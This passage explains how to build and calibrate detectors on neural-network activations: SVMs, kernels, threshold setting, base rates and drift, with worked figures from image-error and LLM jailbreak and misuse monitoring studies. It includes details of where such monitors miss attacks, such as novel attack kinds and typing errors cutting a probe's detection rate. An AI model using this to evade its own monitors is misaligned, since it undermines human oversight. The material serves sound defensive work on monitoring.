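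An SVM's score is not a probability, but well-classified examples outside the margin don't affect its boundary, so a large group of obviously bad inputs can't shift it. With good data and a sensible C, a linear probe and an SVM often learn similar boundaries, and the choice between them probably matters less than the choice of layer or training examples.

### Putting the activations on one scale

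Before training either kind of detector, developers usually standardise the activations. They subtract each activation's mean over the training set and divide by its standard deviation, which gives every activation a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over that set.

This is because the ½||w||² term depends on the units of the activations. Suppose the second activation in the example were 100 times smaller, so that the bad inputs were at (2, 0.03), (3, 0.02) and (3, 0.03). It would carry the same information, but it would need a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect on the score, and the ½||w||² term penalizes large weights heavily. The widest-margin detector in the new units therefore relies almost entirely on the first activation, with w ≈ (2.0, 0.06) and b ≈ −3.0. An input at (1, 3) in the old units scored 0.5 and was flagged. In the new units it is at (1, 0.03) and scores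 about −1, so the detector passes it.

Activations inside a network differ in scale, and these differences don't necessarily reflect how useful each activation is for detection. Standardising is a convention that puts them all on the same scale before training, but it can inflate an activation that is almost always constant and varies only through noise.

The builder should compute the averages and standard deviations from the training set alone, because including the test set would leak information from it into training. The builder saves these values with the detector and applies them unchanged to every later input. For a linear detector, this scaling adds no computation at run time, because the builder can fold the division into the weights and the subtraction into the bias b.

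### Curved boundaries

In some arrangements, no flat boundary can separate good inputs from bad ones. For example, a good input might lie at (0, 0) and bad ones at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). With a linear score, the point halfway between two others gets the average of their scores, so if both bad inputs score above 0, the good input does too.

We can solve this by adding a third number, the sum of the squares of the first two, which is 0 for the good input and 4 for both bad ones. A flat boundary where the third number equals 2 separates the good input from the bad ones. In the original two dimensions, that boundary is a circle. But the number of possible extra features grows very quickly. Cortes and Vapnik note that a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5, for inputs of 200 numbers each, may need a space of a billion dimensions.

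Kernels make it possible to work in such a space without ever computing the coordinates. Since w is a weighted sum of support vectors xᵢ, the score can be written as

score = α₁y₁(x₁·x) + α₂y₂(x₂·x) + … + b

where αᵢ is the weight on support vector i. In the six-input example every αᵢ is 0.125. For the new input (2, 2), the products with the two bad support vectors are both 10 and those with the two good ones are both 2, so the score is 0.125 × (10 + 10 − 2 − 2) − 1.5 = 0.5, as before. The new input enters this formula only through its products with the support vectors, and the same is true of the calculation that finds the αᵢ. Replacing each product with a function K(xᵢ, x) that equals the product of the two expanded vectors therefore gives the curved boundary directly.

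The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

K(u, v) = exp(−γ||u − v||²)

The similarity between two inputs is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score compares an input's similarity to known bad examples with its similarity to known good ones. The builder chooses γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a poor choice can ruin the detector. For example, two unrelated inputs with 2,048 standardised activations have a squared distance of around 4,096, since each activation contributes about 2. With γ = 1, their similarity is exp(−4,096), which is effectively zero. The detector could then memorise its training set perfectly but give almost every new input the same score, the constant term b. With γ = 1/2,048, the similarity is about 0.14, so the score varies with an input's distance from the training examples.

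An RBF kernel is worth trying when the detector uses few activations, there are plenty of examples, and the bad inputs surround the good ones or form several separate clusters. With thousands of activations and a modest training set, a linear detector is the safer starting point. Gorbett and Blanchard found that linear SVMs generalised better than other kernels on their image classifiers, although SafetyNet, which they consider the closest earlier detector to their own, used an RBF kernel. An RBF kernel also requires more computation. With 300 support vectors and 2,048 activations, it needs about 600,000 multiplications per score, compared with 2,048 for a linear detector, and a detector on a language model may have to compute a score for every token.

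### Training on good inputs alone

Sometimes the builder has no bad examples, or expects the next bad inputs to look nothing like the last ones. A one-class SVM learns from good inputs only. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region of the space such that a new input from the same source falls outside it with a probability of at most ν, a number that the builder picks in advance. With the RBF kernel, the rule is

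alarm if α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + … < ρ

All the support vectors are now good inputs, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the cutoff ρ. With a larger ν, more of the good examples can fall outside the region, which makes the region tighter and alarms more frequent.

A one-class SVM and an ordinary SVM treat inputs far from the training data differently. In the worked example, the linear SVM gives an input at (−3, −3) a score of −4.5, which rates it as more clearly good than the good examples, though it resembles nothing in the training set. A one-class rule with γ = 0.5 and equal weight on the three good inputs flags this input, because its average similarity to them is about 0.00004, compared with 0.78 for an input at (0.5, 0.5).

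A one-class SVM flags any unusual input, even if it is harmless. A normal photograph taken in strange light may be as far from the training data as an attack, and the SVM has no examples of attacks from which to learn the difference. If representative bad examples exist, a two-class detector can learn from them.

The settings of a one-class SVM are hard to choose without examples of distorted or adversarial inputs. Craighero and colleagues trained one-class SVMs on the activations of an image classifier's own training images, one for each layer they used. They chose the settings ν and γ by measuring accuracy on a validation set that included labelled attacks, and they used labelled attacks again to combine the layers. The complete detector therefore depended on knowing at least one attack.

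Scaling matters even more here, because the RBF kernel relies entirely on distances. Craighero and colleagues went beyond standardising and whitened the activations, which means rotating them into uncorrelated directions and then giving each direction the same spread. An attack may move an image slightly in a direction in which normal images hardly vary, and whitening magnifies that movement. In one test, on Carlini-Wagner attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier, whitening raised the AUROC from 0.826 to 0.902. Whitening needs many examples. With 950 examples and 2,058 activations, more than half of the directions have no measured spread, so rescaling them would mean dividing by zero.

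### Why a flat boundary can be enough

Linear detectors work somewhat better than one might expect, given how complicated the networks are. Gorbett and Blanchard attribute this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, citing a result from *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017). In two dimensions, most points in a large random cloud have others all around them, so no straight line can separate such a point from the rest. But if 2.7 million points are drawn at random from a 100-dimensional ball, there is a more than 99% chance that every point can be separated from all the others by its own flat boundary.

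Two facts about high dimensions explain this. First, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, only about 0.003% (0.9¹⁰⁰) of the volume is within 90% of the radius from the center. Second, random directions are almost perpendicular to one another. Along the direction of a random point x in this ball, x extends nearly the full radius, while other points typically extend about a tenth of it, on either side of the center.

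If a flat boundary is perpendicular to x, at 71% of the radius, the chance that any given other point lies beyond it is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Among 2.7 million points there are about 7 trillion ways to choose x and one other point, so the expected number of failures is roughly 0.003. The separating weights are the coordinates of x, so they require no iterative training. Gorban and Tyukin also simulated sets of 20,000 random points from a cube and found that points were separable more often than their simple estimates implied.

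The practical aim was to repair an AI system without retraining it. When the system makes an error, an engineer adds a linear classifier that recognises that situation without affecting how the system handles all other situations.

Detecting bad inputs is harder because the detector must separate one whole group from another. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) acknowledges that it is no longer obvious that a flat boundary between two sets exists when the points far outnumber the dimensions, but argues that random samples from a range of realistic distributions are still separable with high probability. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin extend the theory to wider classes of distribution in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020), and apply it to clusters of errors as well as single errors. They add that the same geometry makes AI systems easier to attack.

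These theorems assume fairly regular distributions, such as a uniform ball or independent coordinates. Activations are usually correlated, so 2,048 of them may behave like a much smaller number of dimensions. More fundamentally, the 2017 theorem doesn't show that a detector will catch new errors. The boundary that isolates one error x is perpendicular to x, so it would miss a second error in an unrelated direction, which would extend only a short way towards it. A detector can catch new bad inputs only if they share some direction with the old ones. Whether they do depends on the base model and the inputs, so it can't be determined from geometry alone.

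### When perfect separation means nothing

If almost anything is separable in high dimensions, then separating the training data is no achievement. The mathematician Thomas Cover worked out exactly how easy it is. Points are in general position when they have no special alignments; in a plane, for example, no three may lie on one line. For n points in general position in d dimensions, the number of ways to label them good or bad that a flat boundary can reproduce is

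2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1, and is zero if k is larger than n − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that some boundary reproduces. If a boundary that does so can pass exactly through the new point, then a tiny shift either way puts the point on whichever side one likes, and the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways is the count for the same points in one dimension fewer. The new total is the old total plus that number, and repeating the step gives the formula. (Orhan's version has boundaries through the origin. Allowing the constant b has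 the same effect as one extra dimension.)

With two activations, the count gives:

| Points | Possible labellings | Separable labellings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 22 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 |

The six inputs in the worked example are in general position, so even if their labels were assigned by coin toss, there would be a 50% chance that some straight line separated the two classes perfectly.

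When n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. A balanced training set built from the 475 test images that Gorbett and Blanchard's CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong has 950 examples, each with 2,058 features. (The ten softmax values add up to 1, which removes one dimension but makes no difference here.) If the examples are in general position, a linear SVM with a large enough C can separate them perfectly. It could do the same with random labels, so perfect training accuracy on this set is not evidence that the features distinguish misclassified images from correctly classified ones.

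Having slightly more examples than features doesn't solve the problem. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that a linear classifier has a capacity of two random examples per adjustable weight. With 2,058 features and a constant there are 2,059 weights, so the capacity is 4,118 examples. Half of all labellings are separable at that size, and the share falls from nearly all at 3,500 examples to almost none at 5,000.

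Cover also asked when the training data determine the label of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data classify it as good and others classify it as bad. With 950 examples and 2,058 features, every new point in general position is ambiguous, because any labelling of 951 points is also separable. For random labels, the proportion of ambiguous points falls to about 10% only at about 11 examples per weight, or roughly 22,600 examples in this case.

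Cover deliberately left out two things that help in practice when the training set is small. Inputs of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods such as the SVM place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes instead of picking any boundary that fits. A detector trained on 950 examples can therefore still work well on new inputs, although its training accuracy isn't evidence that it does.

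Real activations may also be harder to separate than the formula implies. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and prove that fewer labellings are then separable. If the 950 activation vectors all lay in a flat 300-dimensional slice of the space, the capacity would be about 600 examples, and a random labelling of all 950 would almost certainly not be separable. Builders rarely know the effective dimension of their activations, so measuring how easily the detector can memorise is better than calculating it.

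### Held-out data and shuffled labels

The basic check on a detector is to score it on examples that weren't used in training. Gorbett and Blanchard did this with five-fold cross-validation, and their SVM reached an AUROC of 0.939 for ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10. A detector that had only memorised its training examples would have scored about 0.5, so the SVM had learned something general. But the highest softmax probability alone, with no training, reached 0.930, so the 2,048 hidden activations added very little for this kind of error.

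A second check is to shuffle the labels at random among the examples and repeat the whole training procedure. Shuffling keeps the number of good and bad labels the same but breaks any link between labels and activations. The training accuracy on shuffled labels measures how well the detector can memorise. If it is 100%, then 100% training accuracy on the real labels is no evidence of learning. The held-out AUROC on shuffled labels should be close to 0.5 on average, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the procedure.

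Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a score chance alone can produce. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes this as a formal test of whether a classifier has found a real class structure in its data. If the builder shuffles 999 times and no shuffled run scores as high as the real held-out score, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The test is most useful for small test sets, where an AUROC of 0.65 could be due to chance.

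The shuffled runs must repeat every step the builder took with the real labels. If the builder tried 32 layers and kept the best, each shuffled run must do the same, or the comparison will unfairly favour the real score. The shuffle should also respect how the data were made. Suppose each photograph appears in five blurred versions with the same label, and the split has put versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. Shuffling the five labels separately hides this leak because it gives the versions conflicting labels. Shuffling by photograph, so that all five versions receive the same random label, exposes the leak, because the detector can then recognise test images from their copies in the training set and score well above 0.5 on random labels. For matched pairs with opposite labels, the equivalent is to toss a coin for each pair and swap its two labels on heads.

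Passing the test is weak evidence that a detector is useful. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the p-value can be low even when the structure in the data is weak. With enough examples, a detector with an AUROC of 0.55 will pass easily and still be useless as an alarm. The test also doesn't show what the detector has learned. If every bad prompt in the data happens to end with a question mark and no good prompt does, a detector of question marks will get a perfect score and pass, because shuffling the labels destroys that pattern along with any real one.

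## Setting the alarm threshold

A trained detector gives each input a score, and the builder must decide how high a score has to be to raise an alarm. The training threshold of 0 is rarely right, because it depends on the examples and penalties used in training, not on how many false alarms people will tolerate. The builder usually scores a calibration set of good inputs not used in training, chooses a tolerable false positive rate (FPR), and sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the inputs' scores. With 999 good inputs and a tolerable FPR of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and any later input that scores above it raises an alarm.

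Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used this rule to compare jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*. The builder can apply the rule without any bad inputs, which helps when future attacks are unknown. But the rule controls only the FPR, so the builder has to measure the TPR separately on bad inputs.

### What the calibration set guarantees

If a new good input comes from the same source as the 999 calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 10 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top ten and causing a false alarm. This rate holds for any detector, however badly it separates good inputs from bad ones.

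Split conformal methods turn the argument into a formula. For a calibration set of n good inputs, they compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p is no larger than the tolerable FPR. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that a good input then sets off the alarm with at most the chosen probability. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 99 calibration inputs an alarm set to 1% could never go off.

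The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, so the true FPR for any one set can be higher. With 999 inputs, it will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues note that an average guarantee may not satisfy someone who has only one calibration set, and they construct a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of sets, such as 95%.

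*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a similar rule to a single threshold. To be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 1%, a builder with 999 good inputs would set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. This higher threshold detects fewer bad inputs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on step-by-step maths solutions, and monitors with the stricter guarantee caught fewer wrong answers.

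The stricter rule also needs more data. For an FPR of 1%, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold if none of the n inputs scores in the top 1% of the true distribution. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 inputs. The minimum is 59 inputs for an FPR of 5% and 2,995 for an FPR of 0.1%.

All of these results assume that future good inputs resemble the calibration set. They also apply only to the FPR across all good inputs combined. A detector with an FPR of 1% could flag half of all harmless security questions, if those make up 2% of good inputs and it flags no other good inputs.

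The builder also has to decide what counts as one input. If a detector checks an agent ten times during a task, with an FPR of 5% per check, a harmless task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when the checks are independent. Gao points out that the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50% if they aren't. The builder can account for this by calibrating the threshold on the highest score from each harmless task. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* sets its thresholds for whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

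### When bad inputs are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are bad, and its operator is choosing between two thresholds for the same detector:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPR | 95% | 80% |
| FPR | 1% | 0.1% |
| Bad inputs caught | 950 | 800 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.7% | 44% |

At the lower threshold, about eleven of every twelve alarms are false. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad inputs, the same detector at the same threshold would be right in 99% of its alarms. If π is the share of inputs that are bad, then

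share of alarms that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

and when π is tiny, the FPR dominates the result.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins, and argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day, including two break-ins that leave ten records each. Even if the software catches all 20 records, its FPR must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the TPR to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 cuts it to about 2%. Based on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, Axelsson expected most people to have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms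 were false. By that standard, even the higher threshold in the table produces too many false alarms if people have to respond to every alarm.

The lower threshold catches 150 more bad inputs but raises 8,991 more false alarms, or about 60 for each extra catch. It is therefore the better choice only if missing a bad input does at least 60 times as much harm as a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues build this kind of judgement into the choice of threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates rather than fixing an FPR. The weights are 50 for false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Because the weights apply to rates, a single missed attack can count for more than a single false alarm despite its lower weight. If one input in a thousand is an attack, weighting the FPR ten times as heavily as the miss rate makes one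 missed attack count as much as about 100 false alarms.

### Equal AUROCs, different alarms

The AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms to use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a usable threshold. Suppose detector A scores 80% of bad inputs above every good one and can't distinguish the other 20% from good inputs. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Detector B scores every bad input above 90% of the good ones but below the remaining 10%, so its AUROC is also 0.9. At an FPR of 1%, detector A catches about 80% of bad inputs, while detector B catches none because its threshold has to lie among the top-scoring good inputs, above every bad one.

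Real detectors with similar AUROCs can also catch different shares of attacks when their thresholds are set for the same FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks. On Llama-2, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, had an average AUROC of 0.935, and GradSafe, which uses gradients instead, had 0.937. With thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, MTK caught 12.5% of attacks and GradSafe caught 22.0%. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher AUROC than a linear probe (0.962 versus 0.938) but caught fewer attacks (17.4% versus 41.6%).

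The TPR can also change abruptly near the chosen threshold. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK's TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% as its FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Someone who had fixed the FPR at 5% in advance might well accept 7.6% after seeing that part of the ROC curve.

Training a detector for low FPRs only sometimes helps. Gao tried this with a detector that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. With the threshold set for an FPR of at most 10%, the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell, even though the AUROC dropped from 0.934 to 0.918. A version trained for a 5% limit did worse than ordinary training, with a TPR of 57.4% instead of 71.9%.

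### How many good examples a low FPR needs

After setting a threshold, the builder should measure the FPR on fresh good inputs, because the FPR on the calibration set will be close to the chosen rate by construction. When the FPR is low, the estimate depends on few false alarms. Ten false alarms among 10,000 good inputs give an estimate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval for the count is about 5 to 18, so the true FPR could be from 0.05% to 0.18%. At the higher threshold in the table, 62% of alarms would be right if the FPR were 0.05%, but 30% if it were 0.18%. With 100 false alarms among 100,000 good inputs, the interval would narrow to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

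A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, some of the language models used as comparison detectors flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the 95% interval for their false alarm rate still reached 0.12%.

These calculations assume independent examples, so a thousand near-copies of one prompt count as little more than one example. One of Gao's tests used an agent that operates customer-management software and had only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration. Certifying a false-positive rate of even 10% requires at least 29, so Gao set no threshold for that test.

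### What an alarm can trigger

Schirmer and colleagues mention that an operator could respond to an alarm by stopping the output, running a stronger checker or calling in a human. The tolerable false positive rate depends heavily on which response the operator picks.

Refusing is immediate and needs no staff, but every false alarm denies service to a legitimate user. At the lower threshold in the table, the service would turn away 9,990 legitimate requests to block 950 bad ones.

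Human reviewers can look at the context and correct most of those mistakes, but their time is expensive. At two minutes per alarm, they would spend about 365 hours per million inputs at the lower threshold and about 60 at the higher one. They are also slow, so unless the service holds back its reply, they can only respond after the harm is done.

Adding a slower automatic check is often the best compromise. Suppose the 10,940 alarms from the lower threshold go to a language model that confirms 90% of the bad inputs and wrongly confirms 5% of the good ones. Together, the two stages catch 855 bad inputs with about 500 false alarms. That is more bad inputs and fewer false alarms than with the higher threshold, and the language model reads only 1.1% of the traffic. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both stages may misclassify the same harmless inputs.

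Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's decision when the score falls below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of inputs gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The error rose again when many more cases were sent to Flash. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage but refused only 0.05%.

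### Drift and recalibration

A threshold can stop working when the good inputs change. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the detectors on real users' harmless prompts. The linear probe's FPR rose to between 12.4% and 19.8%, depending on the language model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. The rise was partly due to the probe having also been trained on Dolly prompts, which made it give them unusually low scores.

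Drift can also lower the FPR. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless validation sessions flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions and 2.0% of harmless security requests.

An operator can often notice drift without labels. When bad inputs are rare and the FPR is not extremely low, almost all alarms are false, so the alarm rate is close to the FPR. In the example with the lower threshold, the alarm rate would be 1.09%. If it jumps to 2%, either the good inputs have changed or an attack is under way, and reading a sample of the flagged inputs should show which. The conformal p-values give an earlier warning, because good inputs should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 20% of the p-values fall below 0.1, instead of about 10%, the traffic no longer resembles the calibration set.

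When samples are small, a higher false positive rate (FPR) on test data could be due to chance, so it needs a statistical check. Gao set a threshold to keep the FPR at or below 10%, but the detector then flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probability of an FPR at least that high would have been 0.17%, even allowing for uncertainty in the threshold.

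Recalibration means scoring a fresh set of good inputs and taking the quantile again. It restores the FPR, but whether it restores the TPR depends on which inputs' scores drifted. In the ten-input example used to explain the AUROC, a threshold of 0.5 gave a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.17. If drift adds 0.22 to every score, the FPR rises to 0.5, and raising the threshold to 0.72 restores both original rates. If drift adds 0.22 only to the good inputs' scores, the FPR also rises to 0.5, but any threshold that brings it back to 0.17 reduces the TPR to 0.5 or less. The good inputs' scores are identical in both cases, so the operator needs labelled bad inputs to tell the cases apart.

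When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated the linear probe on real users' prompts, its average TPR on Llama-2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. The earlier figure had depended on a threshold that was unsuitable for real traffic. Drift can also affect the bad inputs. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that typing errors cut a probe's TPR from 97.4% to 85.4% at an FPR of 1%, and recalibration alone could not reverse the loss. In such cases, the builder has to change the detector or its training data.

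Recent traffic is the natural source of new calibration inputs, but it contains some bad ones. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses why such contamination tends to make alarms rarer than intended. If ten of 10,000 recent inputs are bad and eight of those have the highest scores, a threshold at the tenth-highest score, meant to give an FPR of 0.1%, flags only about two good inputs in 10,000 and misses many attacks. Checking the few dozen highest-scoring inputs by hand and removing the bad ones before setting the threshold prevents most of this error.

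## Detecting distorted and adversarial images

Image classifiers fail on damaged photographs, unfamiliar objects, deliberate attacks and some ordinary pictures. Researchers have usually built a separate detector for each problem. Gorbett and Blanchard tested whether one linear SVM could detect all four. Their study, released in 2020 and published in 2022, shows the strengths and limits of the basic method.

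### One SVM for four kinds of failure

Gorbett and Blanchard used three base models trained by other researchers: a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and a wider residual network for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes. For each image they saved the activations of the last hidden layer and the softmax probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest. This gave the SVM 2,058 features for CIFAR-10, 3,048 for ImageNet and 328 for Tiny ImageNet.

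The good class contained images that the base model classified correctly. The bad class contained only images that it got wrong:

- Ordinary mistakes come from each dataset's own test or validation images.
- Distorted images come from ImageNet-C and matching collections for the two smaller datasets, with all 15 kinds of damage at all five severities.
- Out-of-distribution images show, for example, house numbers or landscapes. Gorbett and Blanchard removed classes that resembled the base model's own, which left 74 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10.
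- Attacked images come from the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. One version keeps the overall change small, and the other limits the largest change to any pixel.

They trained a separate SVM for each kind of bad image, then one SVM on all kinds together. Every dataset had equal numbers of good and bad images, and all the scores come from five-fold cross-validation. Most datasets had between 3,500 and 50,000 examples. An exception was the set of ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10, which had only 475 mistakes, so few that training accuracy is meaningless by Cover's function-counting theorem. The baseline was the top softmax probability, which needs no training.

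These are the AUROCs on the ordinary base models:

| Bad images | CIFAR-10, top probability | CIFAR-10, SVM | Tiny ImageNet, top probability | Tiny ImageNet, SVM | ImageNet, top probability | ImageNet, SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| Distorted | 0.945 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.994 | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Unfamiliar scenes | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.994 | 0.830 | 0.983 |
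| Fast gradient sign | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, overall change | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Carlini-Wagner, per pixel | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| All kinds, one detector | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.881 | 0.941 |

The hidden activations helped most with distorted images and unfamiliar scenes, and least with clean photographs that the base model misclassified, where the baseline did better on Tiny ImageNet. This makes sense because the misclassified photographs look like any other clean ones, so the main clue is the base model's low confidence.

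The near-perfect scores on distorted images are weak evidence that the detectors recognise errors, because a detector that compares clean, correctly classified images with distorted, misclassified ones can score well by recognising blur or noise alone. When the good class instead consists of correctly classified distorted images, the SVM's AUROC against misclassified ones is 0.956, compared with about 0.8 for the top softmax probability. This suggests that the activations contain evidence of error beyond the evidence of distortion.

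### Reading the headline figures

The joint AUROCs in the abstract are 0.973 for CIFAR-10, 0.957 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.941 for ImageNet. The first two are for base models trained with outlier exposure, which means they were also trained on unrelated images to spread their probabilities evenly over the classes. Someone using an ordinary base model can expect about 0.969 for CIFAR-10 and 0.931 for Tiny ImageNet.

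Outlier exposure without an SVM did worse than the ordinary baseline on the joint task, with AUROCs of 0.871 for CIFAR-10 and 0.828 for Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it made unfamiliar scenes much easier to detect (0.998), but its AUROC on the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the overall change was 0.752, compared with 0.982 for the ordinary model. Adding the SVM recovered most of that loss, so the SVM is also useful for networks that developers have already tried to make less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

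Two headings in the ImageNet table appear to be swapped in both the preprint and the published version. The table lists the abstract's 0.941 under AUPR, the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the TPR, and lists 0.947 under AUROC. Gorbett and Blanchard write that the SVM beat the baseline in every ImageNet test. This is true if the headings are exchanged, but with the headings as printed, the SVM would have 0.847 on the per-pixel Carlini-Wagner attack, below the baseline's 0.870.

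Another row of the table contains an error that exchanging the headings doesn't fix. For ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects selected because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, the table gives an FPR of 3.5% at a TPR of 95%. A detector with those rates would rank at least 95% of the bad images above 96.5% of the good ones, so its AUROC would be at least 0.95 × 0.965, or about 0.917. The table's two candidates for the AUROC, 0.897 and 0.873, are both lower. At least one of the row's figures must be wrong, so the 3.5% can't be relied on.

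An AUROC of 0.941 also allows many false alarms. To catch 95% of all bad images on ImageNet, the joint SVM had to flag 27.7% of the good ones, compared with 47.2% for the baseline. If one image in ten were bad, only about 28% of the SVM's alarms would be correct. At the same TPR, the single-kind detectors had an FPR of about 2% for unfamiliar scenes, but 39.5% for ordinary mistakes and 44.4% for the per-pixel Carlini-Wagner attack.

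Gorbett and Blanchard suggest using such a detector in a self-driving car. Engineers would collect images on which the old vision system had failed and train an SVM on them, and the detector would alert the driver when a similar image appeared. The SVM's quick training suits this purpose well. But a driver would soon ignore an alarm that went off for a quarter of good images, so the engineers would have to accept a much lower TPR or combine evidence from many video frames.

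### Where the joint detector fails

Gorbett and Blanchard found that the joint detector missed images made with projected gradient descent. The base models' average confidence was almost 100% on these images, compared with 80% on correctly classified ImageNet images and between 25% and 93% on each of the other kinds of bad image.

A linear detector has a single weight for the top probability, so higher confidence must always raise the suspicion score or always lower it. Low confidence is the warning sign for most bad images, but images made with projected gradient descent stand out for their high confidence. An SVM trained only on that attack can give the top probability a weight of the opposite sign, which helps explain its AUROC of 0.996 on ImageNet. Gorbett and Blanchard conclude that these images need their own detector. Running two detectors would fix the problem, but a false alarm from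 either would count, so each would need a stricter threshold.

Very confident errors of other kinds are easier to catch. Gorbett and Blanchard selected CIFAR-10 images with a top probability above 0.99999, excluding those made with projected gradient descent, which left 342 errors of each remaining kind. On this set, the top probability had an AUROC of 0.513, close to chance, while the SVM had 0.922. This is probably the best evidence in the study for reading hidden activations, because the classifier's confidence is almost useless for detecting errors on these images.

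The different kinds of bad image also occupy different parts of the activation space. Gorbett and Blanchard trained SVMs to tell one kind from another and got AUROCs between 0.935 and 1, while the top probability reached only 0.52 to 0.68 on the same pairs. The joint detector therefore finds a boundary with several separate groups of bad images on one side, rather than relying on a sign of error that they all share. A new kind of bad image could fall on the other side of that boundary.

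To measure this risk, they left one kind of bad image out of training and tested the CIFAR-10 detector on it:

| Kind left out | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| House numbers | 0.987 |
| Distorted images | 0.952 |
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.863 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.822 |

When the training set included fast-gradient images, the detector scored 0.999 on them. It scored 1.0 on house numbers and 0.998 on distorted images when trained on those, so leaving either out lowered its score only slightly. An unfamiliar or damaged image may resemble the other bad images closely enough for the detector to catch it, but a new attack may not. The study tested only four attacks, and Gorbett and Blanchard don't claim that the detector is robust to others or even to different settings of the same four.

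### Class scores, filter statistics and nearest neighbours

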